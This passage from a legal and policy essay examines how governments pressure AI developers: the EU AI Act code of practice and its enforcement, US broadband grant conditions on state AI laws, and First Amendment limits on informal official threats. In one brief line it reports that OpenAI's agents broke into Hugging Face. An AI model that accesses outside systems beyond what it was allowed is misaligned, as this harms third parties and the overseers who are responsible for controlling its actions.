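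Companies that sign the code must still obey the law. The main benefit of signing is certainty, because the AI Office mostly checks whether signatories keep to the code. The Commission may also count a signatory's commitments in the company's favor when setting a fine. A developer that refuses to sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are good enough. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggested that these developers compare their measures with the code point by point, and warned that they might receive more requests for information and model access.

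As adopted in 2024, the Act let the Commission impose common rules as a fallback if the code was not finished by August 2, 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate. (The section on license design considers a similar default standard for the United States.) The Commission and the member states judged the code adequate on August 1, 2025.

### Who signed, and whether the fallback made them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU AI code. The first public list of signatories, in August 2025, had about two dozen companies and no major Chinese developer. The European Commission later stated in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that "most of the relevant providers" had signed.

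Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's company xAI complained that the copyright terms went too far and signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency.

The threat of common rules does not explain these choices well. The Commission could impose common rules if the code was late or inadequate, but not because a particular company refused to sign. The experts had already finished the code when companies had to decide, so Meta could refuse without making common rules much more likely. The threat may well have given companies a reason to help write the code, since they would have had less influence over rules the Commission wrote alone.

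The law's existing duties probably mattered more. A company that refuses the code still has to comply with Articles 53 and 55, so it compares the cost of the code with the cost of its own approach. Suppose following the code would cost a developer €40 million. Using its own methods would cost €25 million, plus €10 million to prove they are adequate and answer extra requests. If refusing also raises its chance of a €900 million fine by one percentage point, that adds €9 million in expected fines. Refusing would then cost €44 million, so the developer signs. If the copyright chapter raised the cost of the code to €60 million, the developer would refuse.

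This fits what the companies did. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published safety frameworks before the code existed, so they already had much of what its safety chapter called for. xAI accepted that chapter but rejected the terms it considered harmful to its business. The Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until a year after the first signatures.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks, with no legal penalty for refusing. Companies will evidently sign a promise that commits them to little, even without a threat. Meta later refused to sign the more detailed EU code, which had a law behind it. Because the Seoul pledge was much vaguer than the code, it is weak evidence of how many companies would have accepted the code without the AI Act.

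### Is the code really voluntary?

One objection is that a company can't meaningfully refuse the code. A company that doesn't sign must still satisfy the same Commission, which will compare its methods with the code and may investigate it more closely. The code then works like a binding rule, even though the EU's legislators never voted on its details.

This objection is strongest where the code goes further than the Act. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate their models but not to use outside evaluators, and the Act's preamble mentions "internal or independent external testing". Signatories to the code commit to using independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Commission therefore obtains outside testing that the Act does not clearly let it order. A company that tests only in-house may have to show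 that its own staff test equally well.

In the code's defense, the duties apply whether or not a company signs, and a company that dislikes the code can propose another way to meet them. Common rules would leave less choice. Refusing to sign is not itself a violation, and a company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce it.

If the Commission approved only measures copied from the code, companies would have no more real choice than the northeastern states had in *Virginia v. EPA*. Meta and xAI are the natural test cases, but the Commission has not published a decision on what counts as adequate.

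### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also commission independent evaluations with access to the model's source code (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

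The Commission planned to use these powers only where technical talks with developers were not enough, which makes the powers a conditional threat. It had been holding such talks since 2025 and called them its "first tool of choice". The Act also lets a developer of a high-risk model offer commitments during such talks, which the Commission can then make binding. Like the conditions in a merger approval, these commitments could include a measure that the Commission would have had trouble ordering.

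The first formal requests for information went out three weeks later, on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29 and describes two sets. One covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and went to some of the most advanced developers. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training material nor taken part in the informal talks.

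The second set shows how companies can benefit from cooperating. Those that had stayed out of the informal talks now had to answer formal questions and could be fined for incorrect or misleading answers. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The Commission did not name them, and a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

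The Commission became more forceful after the incidents with OpenAI's agents. On September 11 its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

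A recall may be hard to carry out, because it would also hurt European businesses that depend on the model. It would also do little about a model that is still inside the company, as OpenAI's agents were when they broke into Hugging Face. Fines are a more credible threat. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, and in September Google changed how it presents search results, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported.

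The Commission must also be able to tell whether a developer's safety measures work. Bank regulators spent years learning to judge living wills, and they could check a bank's plan against financial data they already collected. The AI Office has much less experience and still gets most of its information from the developers. According to etailment, the Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself.

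## Grants to states: highways, Medicaid and broadband money tied to AI laws

Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law, but it can offer the state money with conditions. The Supreme Court allows this within limits set mainly in two cases, one about the drinking age and one about Medicaid. In December 2025 President Trump used the same kind of pressure against state AI laws, using money Congress had provided for internet access.

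### How much pressure Congress may apply

In 1984 Congress directed the Department of Transportation to withhold 5 percent of a state's federal highway money if it let people under 21 buy alcohol. South Dakota, where 19-year-olds could buy weak beer, sued. The Twenty-first Amendment, which ended Prohibition, gives states broad control over alcohol, so Congress may not have been able to set a national drinking age itself. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the condition 7–2 in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) without settling that question.

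The Court held that the spending must serve the general welfare, a question on which courts nearly always accept Congress's judgment. Congress must state the condition clearly, so that a state knows what it is agreeing to. The condition must relate to the grant's purpose, and it may not require the state to violate the Constitution. The offer also may not be so coercive that "pressure turns into compulsion". Teaching American History's *South Dakota v. Dole* describes this last limit as the main point of contention in the case.

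The Court upheld the drinking-age condition. The statute specified the age and the penalty. The condition was related to highway money, which is partly meant to make travel safe, because young people were driving to neighboring states where they could drink legally. The loss of 5 percent of that money was small enough to leave the state a choice, although the Center for the Study of Federalism's *South Dakota v. Dole* points out that the Court did not suggest what percentage would be too much.

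Justice O'Connor dissented because she wanted a closer link between a grant's conditions and its purpose. In a passage reproduced in the National Constitution Center's *South Dakota v. Dole*, she wrote that Congress may insist that a highway it pays for be safe, but may not use the money to change state rules with only an "attenuated or tangential" relationship to highways.

The Court first found a grant condition coercive in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012). The case concerned Medicaid, which pays for poor people's health care with federal and state money. In 2010 Congress required states to cover many more low-income adults. It offered to pay most of the added cost, but a state that refused could lose all its federal Medicaid money, including the money for people it already covered. The loss could exceed 10 percent of the state's budget.

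Seven justices considered this coercive. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". His opinion rested partly on the amount of money at stake and partly on his view that the expansion was in effect a new program, which Congress was forcing on states by threatening their money for an old one. He reasoned that states could not have foreseen this when they joined Medicaid decades earlier. Justice Ginsburg disagreed because she saw a single program that Congress was free to enlarge.

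The Court left the expansion in place but barred the federal government from taking existing Medicaid money away from states that refused to expand. Those states would lose only the new funds. Many states did refuse, and ten had still not expanded Medicaid in 2025, which suggests that the threat of losing existing money would have forced at least some of them to accept.

The 5 percent in *Dole* was a share of one grant, while the 10 percent in *NFIB* was a share of a whole budget, so the two figures are further apart than they look. If highway grants made up 5 percent of a state's budget, losing 5 percent of them would cost the state 0.25 percent of that budget, one-fortieth of the share in *NFIB*. The Court has not said where the limit lies between the two.

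States soon cited *NFIB* against the Clean Air Act's highway sanctions, as *Clearing the Air* (2013) describes. In *Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality v. EPA* (2015), Texas and others challenged EPA's decision to include Wise County, near Dallas, in an area that violated the ozone standard. They argued in part that the possible loss of highway money made the Act coercive.

The D.C. Circuit disagreed. The highway sanction puts far less of a state's budget at risk than the Medicaid threat did, because it applies only in the polluted area. Legal Planet's *Clean Air versus States Rights* (2015) called the constitutional ruling very significant. In *Is the Clean Air Act Unconstitutional?*, Adler and Stewart (2016) still saw reasons to doubt the sanctions, which threaten road money to obtain plans for cleaner air.

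| Case | What the federal government wanted | What a state could lose | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dole* (1987) | A drinking age of 21 | 5 percent of its highway money | Lawful |
| *NFIB* (2012) | Medicaid for many more adults | All federal Medicaid money, worth over 10 percent of its budget | Coercive |
| *Mississippi* (2015) | An adequate air pollution plan | Most highway money for the polluted area | Lawful |

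These limits protect states. (Conditions on money paid to companies follow other rules, which the section on government contracts covers.)

### Broadband money and "onerous" AI laws

Congress can override state AI laws by passing a national law, but in 2025 it twice declined. According to Commonplace's *The Patchwork Myth*, the first attempt failed in the Senate by 99 votes to 1, and supporters of the second withdrew it from a defense bill after strong public opposition. President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025.

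The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), uses the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program. Congress created the program in 2021 with $42.45 billion for states to extend fast internet service. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs it. In June 2025 NTIA rewrote the rules to make construction cheaper, which left about $21 billion unused. States had hoped to spend this money on projects such as digital skills training and telehealth, but NTIA had withdrawn its approval for those uses.

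The order put only these leftover "non-deployment" funds at risk, so a state could still build networks regardless of its AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. NTIA then had to make states with listed laws ineligible for the leftover money "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

The order does not define "onerous", but it requires the list to include laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" or that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include laws that make developers publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) named California's frontier AI law and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the list might affect.

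Other agencies had to consider similar conditions for their own discretionary grants. In those programs, a state that already had such a law might qualify without repealing it by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. This would be a smaller concession than repeal, but developers could ignore the law just as freely while the grant lasted.

NTIA missed the March 11, 2026 deadline for the broadband conditions. Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026) reported that NTIA's chief of staff, Brooke Donilon, said that month that the restriction would affect "a handful of states" whose laws directly affected the development of AI. In April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised guidance within about two months. In June, NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, promised it for that summer.

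On September 3, NTIA announced that part of the leftover money would pay for another round of construction. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reported that later guidance would still have to set out the other uses and identify ineligible states. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that a bipartisan group of senators was still asking for that guidance at the end of September. New Hampshire alone had nearly $200 million in leftover funds on hold.

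### How states responded

The threat to withhold broadband money was affecting legislators before anyone knew which laws it covered. Missouri planned to spend $800 million of its $1.7 billion on construction, which left $900 million at risk. When a Republican state senator proposed a bill that would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by AI, colleagues objected that it could cost the state that money. He said he would ask the White House for its views (Broadband Breakfast, *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026).

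Louisiana legislators dropped or stopped work on four bills after the governor's office said the White House opposed them. Republicans lead both states, so the White House's opposition would have mattered there even without the money.

States also had reason to discount the threat. In the inequality from the first section, a target that complies avoids the loss, but a state with no AI law might still never receive the money. The size of the threat therefore depends on how much a law lowers the state's chance of being paid. Suppose Missouri thought it had a 60 percent chance of receiving its $900 million without the law and a 10 percent chance with it. Passing the law would then cost it $450 million on average. If Missouri came to doubt that NTIA would release the money to anyone, and lowered its estimate of its chance without the law to 20 percent, the expected cost would fall to $90 million.

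Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations*, which covered a leaked draft of the order, reported that many people expected states to lose the leftover funds anyway. Roth later said NTIA was assuming the money would be spent, but each missed deadline made that assumption harder to rely on.

Some states enacted AI laws despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after it was issued. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

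Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order singled out, did retreat. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based mainly on giving people notice. No court had ruled on the original law by then, but xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it, so it is hard to say whether the broadband money played any part.

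The national figures are also ambiguous. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) counted 109 new state AI laws by July 1, down from 121 a year earlier. The number of states passing them fell more sharply, from 39 to 29. States that had passed a law averaged $742 million in total broadband funding, and the others averaged $921 million. One would expect such a gap if the money deterred states, but moving California, which Brennen expected to pass a law soon, into the first group would cut it from $179 million to about $94 million. (The article assigns the two recalculated averages to the wrong groups, as its own totals show.) Total funding is also a poor measure of the threat, because only the leftover part was at risk.

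A different condition in the same program carries a specific threat and has influenced state legislation. Since June 2025 NTIA has required states to agree not to enforce net neutrality or broadband price laws against companies that take part in BEAD. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners* (2026) explains that the rule covers everything a participating company does in the state, including service provided without federal money. California legislators dropped a bill to cap broadband prices for poor households after NTIA told them that participating companies would have to be exempt.

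California also had to decide whether to accept $1.42 billion for construction. Dayen warned that accepting would stop the state from enforcing its internet rules for 14 years (*Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026). Barbara van Schewick, a Stanford law professor, urged California to sue before taking the money (Jefferson Public Radio, *California is poised to get $1.4 billion for broadband*, 2026). Instead, the state took the money in early November but insisted that it still wanted to enforce its rules (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). NTIA did not change its position.

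A state with one of the country's strongest net neutrality laws accepted these terms, at least formally, in exchange for money it could spend. States had much less to gain from accepting the AI condition, because NTIA had not yet approved most uses of the leftover funds.

### Whether the condition is lawful

The AI condition is weak on clear notice. The 2021 broadband law does not mention state AI laws, and a state reading the executive order cannot tell whether its own law is "onerous". NTIA could partly fix this by publishing its list before states accept the leftover money, so that each state would know which law would disqualify it from the grant. But *Dole* requires Congress to state the condition, and states had known their total allocations since 2023, more than two years before the order.

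The order tries to link state AI laws to the purpose of the broadband money by directing NTIA to explain how differing state laws threaten broadband projects, the growth of AI services that need fast networks, and the goal of universal access. Courts have been lenient about requiring such a link, and people do want faster connections partly to use new services. Still, a law that makes a developer report a dangerous incident has little effect on whether a farm gets a fiber line. The drinking age was more directly connected to road safety, and Justice O'Connor thought even that connection was too loose.

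States would have a harder time showing coercion. Missouri's budget is around $50 billion a year, so its $900 million is a one-time sum worth less than 2 percent of a year's spending. That is far below the Medicaid threat in *NFIB*, and the order does not affect the construction money. The condition also doesn't require a state to violate the Constitution, since no state has a constitutional duty to regulate AI. A state could still argue, as in *NFIB*, that the government was using money promised for one purpose to control something else.

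The administration's biggest legal problem is that Congress did not write the condition. *Dole*, *NFIB* and *Mississippi* all concerned terms in statutes. Congress controls spending, so an agency needs statutory authority to add terms. The order relies on provisions of the broadband law that govern how states receive and use the money, including one that lets NTIA approve uses that Congress did not list if they further the program's goals. The administration can argue that this discretion includes setting terms, but approving what a state buys with the money is different from barring it from buying anything because it has an AI law.

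Courts faced a similar question in President Trump's first term, when the Justice Department made police grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. Several federal appeals courts held that Congress had not authorized the conditions, but the Second Circuit upheld them in 2020. The rulings depended on the wording of the grant statute, so a court could also rule either way on BEAD.

The failed 2025 Senate proposal makes the administration's argument harder to make. It would have tied some broadband money to a pause in enforcing state AI laws, which is close to what the order does. The proposal would have been largely unnecessary if Congress had already given NTIA this power, though courts usually give little weight to failed bills.

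In March 2026 senior House Democrats called the AI condition "blatantly unlawful" and an impoundment, which is a refusal by the executive branch to spend money Congress has provided. The order calls for the condition to be applied "to the maximum extent allowed" by federal law, so if federal law does not allow it at all, NTIA can follow the order without applying the condition.

Until NTIA declared a state ineligible, the state might have trouble showing in a lawsuit that it had lost anything. The delay therefore helped the administration somewhat, because legislators could worry about the condition while courts had little to review. It also had a drawback, because a state that agreed to drop a bill got no money in return.

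### One national policy or fifty

The administration argues in the order for a single national policy because 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for new companies, and slow the United States in a race with its adversaries. It also objects that some states regulate conduct outside their borders and that laws like Colorado's original one could make models give false answers to avoid unequal results. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, cited 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states in 2026 as evidence that states were taking different approaches.

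Defenders of state laws reply that few of these bills pass and that most that do are harmless to developers. *The Patchwork Myth* cites a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, which found that only 33 of the 276 state AI laws enacted between 2023 and 2025 regulated how private businesses develop or use AI. The rest did things like fund research or set up task forces. Defenders also argue that the states are testing approaches that Congress could later adopt.

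The administration's argument is strongest for frontier models. A developer generally trains one model for the whole country and can't easily run different safety tests on it for each state. But the leading states have chosen similar methods in their frontier laws. Small differences in definitions and reporting deadlines would still add costs, though probably less than one would expect from a count of 1,200 bills.

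Even if a single policy is better, withholding grants is an unreliable way to get one. If Missouri drops its bill and California keeps its law, a developer that sells in both states still has to follow California's rules. The administration would need nearly every state with a large market to give in, and those states are best able to do without the money.

Congress could set a uniform rule directly by statute. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from adding duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November 2026 its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Her change would set a national minimum but leave much of the variation the administration objects to. Democrats won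 majorities in both houses that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so a law that simply replaces state rules with lighter federal ones looks unlikely before 2029.

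## Informal threats and the First Amendment

Officials can also pressure a company without attaching conditions, by writing a letter, making a speech or inviting its executives to a meeting, a practice often called jawboning. The First Amendment, which forbids government to abridge freedom of speech, sets one of the few firm limits on it. Officials may try to persuade a company to stop carrying someone's speech, but may not threaten it into doing so.

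### A commission that could not punish anyone

In 1956 Rhode Island created a Commission to Encourage Morality in Youth. The commission could not ban a book or fine a seller, but it could recommend prosecutions for obscenity. It sent distributors notices listing the books and magazines it considered unfit for readers under 18. One wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, received at least 35 of them. In one, the commission wrote that the firm's cooperation would "eliminate the necessity of our recommending prosecution".

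The commission sent the same lists to the police, and an officer usually visited Silverstein soon afterwards to ask what he had done about them. By then he had generally stopped filling orders and begun collecting unsold copies from shops, so adults could not buy the books either. The lists included the bestselling novel *Peyton Place* and issues of *Playboy*. The state later conceded that several of the listed publications were not legally obscene.

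Four publishers sued. Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court answered that "people do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" and held the scheme unconstitutional. It also objected that the commission had bypassed the courts, where a prosecutor would have had to prove that a book was obscene. The commission only had to take a vote, and it gave publishers no hearing.

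Justice Harlan dissented, partly because a distributor who disagreed could have sued or waited for a prosecution. The majority explained in a footnote that this was unlikely because a distributor loses little by dropping a few titles. In the inequality c ≤ p × L, his cost c is close to zero, so even a small chance p of prosecution is enough to make him comply. Most of the cost falls on the publisher, whom the commission never contacted. An official who wants to silence someone may therefore find it easier to threaten that person's business partners.

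The Court still allowed law enforcement officers to talk privately with a distributor to give him genuine advice on obeying a valid law.

### The family viewing hour

In 1974, members of Congress were pressing the FCC to act on sex and violence on television, but the Communications Act forbids the FCC to censor programs. The FCC's chairman, Richard Wiley, instead held private meetings with the three big networks and their trade association between October 1974 and April 1975. According to LexPlug's *Writers Guild of America v. American Broadcasting*, he urged them to adopt a policy such as a family viewing hour and warned that formal government action might be necessary if they did not regulate themselves.

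CBS proposed the policy, ABC and NBC quickly followed, and in April 1975 the association wrote it into its code. Broadcasters were to keep shows unsuitable for a family audience out of the first hour of network prime time and the hour before it.

Writers, directors and actors sued, as did the producer of the comedy *All in the Family*, which CBS had moved to a later time. The FCC replied that it had taken no action and that one commissioner had only expressed his views. After weeks of testimony, Judge Ferguson held in *Writers Guild of America, West, Inc. v. FCC* (1976) that the FCC could make suggestions, but that it had made threats and so violated the First Amendment. He also held that, by using informal pressure, the FCC had evaded the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires an agency to announce a proposed rule and take public comments.

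Ferguson also held the networks liable. He reasoned that broadcasters had a duty to choose their own programs, and that by giving in they had become enforcers of government policy. They could owe damages, but the FCC was protected by the government's immunity from suit. On this reasoning, a company that gives in to an unlawful threat may have to pay for the harm even if the agency does not. Ferguson left each broadcaster free to keep the family hour by its own choice.

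The Ninth Circuit vacated the ruling in 1979, holding that the FCC should consider the claims first. It made no finding that Wiley's pressure was lawful. Ferguson had rejected this route because he thought fairness required someone other than the FCC to decide what the FCC had done. In 1983, eight years after broadcasters adopted the policy, the FCC concluded that Wiley had not coerced anyone.

### Leniency can be a threat too

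Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. In 2017 she began investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA) offered its members. Some of it was illegal because it covered people who committed crimes with their guns.

After a gunman killed 17 people at a Florida high school in February 2018, Vullo met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's of London. According to the NRA, she raised technical violations unrelated to the NRA and said she would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. Lloyd's agreed. In April she sent insurers and banks letters encouraging them to review their ties to the NRA. Lloyd's and two other firms later signed settlements with fines of $1.3 million to $7 million, and promised not to provide NRA-endorsed insurance programs even where these were lawful.

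The Supreme Court held unanimously in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) that the NRA's allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Vullo could pursue the illegal insurance and criticize the NRA as harshly as she liked, but she could not use her enforcement power to punish the NRA's advocacy, even though the insurers had broken the law.

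Courts commonly weigh four factors to tell a threat from persuasion. No single one decides the matter.

| Factor | *Bantam Books* | Family viewing hour | *Vullo* (as alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Notices phrased almost as orders | Urging, in meetings and speeches | Polite letters, but a blunt private meeting |
| The official's authority | Could only recommend prosecution | FCC licensed television stations | Could investigate, bring charges and settle for fines |
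| How the target understood it | Withdrew the books to avoid court | Adopted a policy it had not wanted | Lloyd's board came to see guns as a regulatory matter |
| Stated consequence | Prosecution | Formal action if self-regulation failed | Pursuit of unrelated violations |

An official with little authority over a company can still coerce it. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled against an Illinois sheriff who had pressed credit card companies, which he did not regulate, to stop serving a website with adult advertisements. By contrast, the Ninth Circuit found no coercion when Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amazon in 2021 to complain that it was promoting a book with false claims about COVID-19. A single senator could not punish Amazon, and her letter contained no threat. The Congressional Research Service notes that courts acknowledge the line between persuasion and coercion is not always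 clear.

In 2022 the Second Circuit applied the same four factors in *Vullo* and found no coercion. It judged the letters by their mild tone and treated the Lloyd's meeting as ordinary settlement talks. The Supreme Court read the letters in light of the meeting and reached the opposite result. Justice Gorsuch wrote separately that the factors are only "guideposts", as SCOTUSblog reported. The underlying question is whether a reasonable person would take the official's conduct as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech.

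### Why *Murthy* never reached that question

During the COVID-19 pandemic, officials at the White House and several agencies repeatedly asked social media companies to do more to address false claims about vaccines and elections. Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued to stop the officials. Lower courts sided with the plaintiffs, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) the Supreme Court ruled six to three that none of them had standing, the right to bring a case in federal court.

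To have standing, a plaintiff must show an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The plaintiffs were suing the government over posts that the companies had removed, so they had to show that a particular official had pressed a particular company about a particular topic before that company suppressed the plaintiffs' posts on it. Because they wanted an order against future pressure, they also had to show that this would probably happen again.

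The companies' own policies made this very hard. Facebook had removed some false health claims since 2018, before the pandemic. It had restricted the activist Jill Hines, the plaintiff with the best evidence, before nearly all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Those contacts had largely died down by the time she sued in 2022.

Suppose a company removes 80 of every 100 posts of a certain kind under its own policy, and 90 after officials complain. The pressure caused only 10 of the 90 removals, and a user whose post was removed probably can't tell whether it was one of them. Causation was easier to prove in *Bantam Books* because Silverstein testified that he withdrew the books to avoid a court case.

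The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The three dissenters thought they had, and the Louisiana Attorney General's office still quotes their description of the conduct as "blatantly unconstitutional". Outsiders will find pressure hardest to challenge when many officials apply it to a company that already had its own reasons to comply. AI developers already train their models to refuse some requests, so a user who suspected that officials were behind a new refusal would have much the same trouble proving it as Hines did.

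### Rulings and settlements in 2025 and 2026

The NRA won in the Supreme Court but later lost its case because of qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless earlier decisions had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. In July 2025, the Second Circuit held in *Nat'l Rifle Ass'n of Am. v. Vullo* (2025) that, as of 2018, no decision had clearly forbidden a regulator from acting against the business dealings, rather than the speech, of a speaker's partners, and it ordered judgment for Vullo. The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on February 23, 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

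The NRA had sued almost eight years earlier. Its claims against New York's governor and the department had already failed because states have their own immunity from such suits. Officials who act after the 2024 ruling will find it harder to argue the law was unclear.

The Second Circuit also separated two claims that courts often run together. Coercion is a threat made beforehand to change what someone says, while retaliation is punishment afterwards for having said it. (The next section covers an AI developer's retaliation claim against the Pentagon.)

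Bloomberg Government's *The Supreme Court's Free Speech Warning in NRA Case Matters Now* notes that courts have since cited *Vullo* in cases about speakers of many political views. Some of these cases involved law firms. In the spring of 2025, President Trump issued orders against several firms whose clients or lawyers he objected to. The orders restricted the firms' access to federal buildings and put pressure on their clients by telling government contractors to disclose any business with them. Four firms sued, and all four won in the trial courts that year, with the ruling for Perkins Coie relying partly on *Vullo*. The government appealed. The threat was legally weak, but nine other firms had made deals with the White House without waiting for a court to rule, promising free legal work worth about $940 million in total.

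Other disputes never reach a judge. In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr criticized remarks by the ABC comedian Jimmy Kimmel and said of the broadcasters, "We can do this the easy way or the hard way." ABC suspended the show within hours and brought it back the following week. Carr denied having threatened ABC's licenses. Under the four factors, his comments look at least as coercive as Wiley's 1975 campaign, but ABC did not sue.

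The Trump administration settled the *Murthy* case in March 2026. The agreement limits how three federal agencies may pressure companies to suppress speech, but it covers only the plaintiffs' own speech on five platforms, as DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don't—Establish*. The agencies may still tell a platform that a post is false or harmful, as long as they don't threaten punishment. The Daily Record's *US settles social media censorship case, bars agencies from threatening penalties* (2026) described the agreement more broadly, as barring the agencies from pressuring companies to suppress speech.

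The agreement states that it is not evidence that the plaintiffs' claims were true. DiResta argues that by 2026 the government did not want to defend the previous administration's conduct, so the settlement was not the usual bargain between opponents. An administration can use such a settlement to restrict its successors, much as the FCC let a court strike down merger conditions by declining to defend them.

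### Should agencies regulate by threat?

Wu's defense of agency threats applies mainly to fast-changing industries, where an agency can withdraw a warning more quickly than it can rewrite a rule. Lars Noah, a law professor, had objected in *Administrative Arm-Twisting in the Shadow of Congressional Delegations of Authority* (1997) that agencies use threats to obtain things they have no power to impose, and that companies rarely challenge the threats because they must keep dealing with the agency. Brito adds that the public gets no chance to comment on a policy that an agency imposes through threats.

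Most of the cases above support Noah and Brito. Paperback books, network television and insurance were not changing quickly, so Wu's argument would not justify the threats in those industries. The public had no say in the family viewing policy, and after the courts finished with the case, the FCC judged its own conduct. The Rhode Island case shows the practical harm of skipping a hearing, because the commission suppressed books that a prosecutor could not have banned.

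The pandemic fits Wu's argument better. Knowledge of the virus changed from month to month, so a formal rule on false claims would soon have been outdated. A company can correct an informal policy quickly. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, and it stopped that May as the question came to seem more open. But the episode also shows that the people deciding what is false are more likely to be wrong in a fast-changing field, and users whose posts Facebook removed in the meantime had no hearing.

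These cases all involve speech, however, where American courts are most suspicious of official pressure, so they are not a fair sample. When Norway threatened a packaging tax to get waste agreements, nobody lost a right to speak, and setting the wrong recycling target does less harm than wrongly banning a book. Some of the objections could also be met without giving up speed. Wiley and Vullo did much of their persuading in private meetings, where nobody else could object. An agency could instead publish its warning, name the power it might use and take comments while the warning stood.

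### Is an AI model protected speech?

The rule in *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* applies only to threats aimed at speech, so an AI developer can rely on it only if pressure on its model counts as pressure on speech. In October 2026 a White House official said the government would probably use export controls against AI companies that did not cooperate. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has suggested this could be jawboning, and argues that people express themselves in many protected ways when they develop and use AI.

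Some law supports Cato's position. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor challenged export rules that kept him from posting encryption software online, and a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to show as its own expression. A developer makes somewhat similar choices when it trains a model to answer some questions, refuse others and adopt a certain tone. Users also have a right to receive information, whatever its source.

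The opposing argument is that a model is mainly a machine. It consists of billions of numbers that nobody reads for their meaning, and its developer does not know what it will write next. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide, and the judge was not prepared at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett wrote separately that a company's choices might lose protection if it left them to an AI system.

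First Amendment protection may differ for each thing a developer does. Running the computers that train a model looks like manufacturing, but deciding which answers to reward during training looks more like editing. Posting a finished model for anyone to download resembles publishing source code. If a developer forbids certain uses of its model, that could be a statement of its values or an ordinary term of sale.

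Even if a model is speech, the government may be able to regulate what it does. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that computer code is speech but still upheld a ban on posting a program that broke the copy protection on DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. Such a law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. Pressure to delay a model that can break into computer networks would probably pass this test, but pressure to change a model's answers about a president almost certainly would not.

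Cato worries that an official could call a model dangerous when the real objection is to its politics. A company would then need evidence of the official's motive, such as the record of a private meeting.

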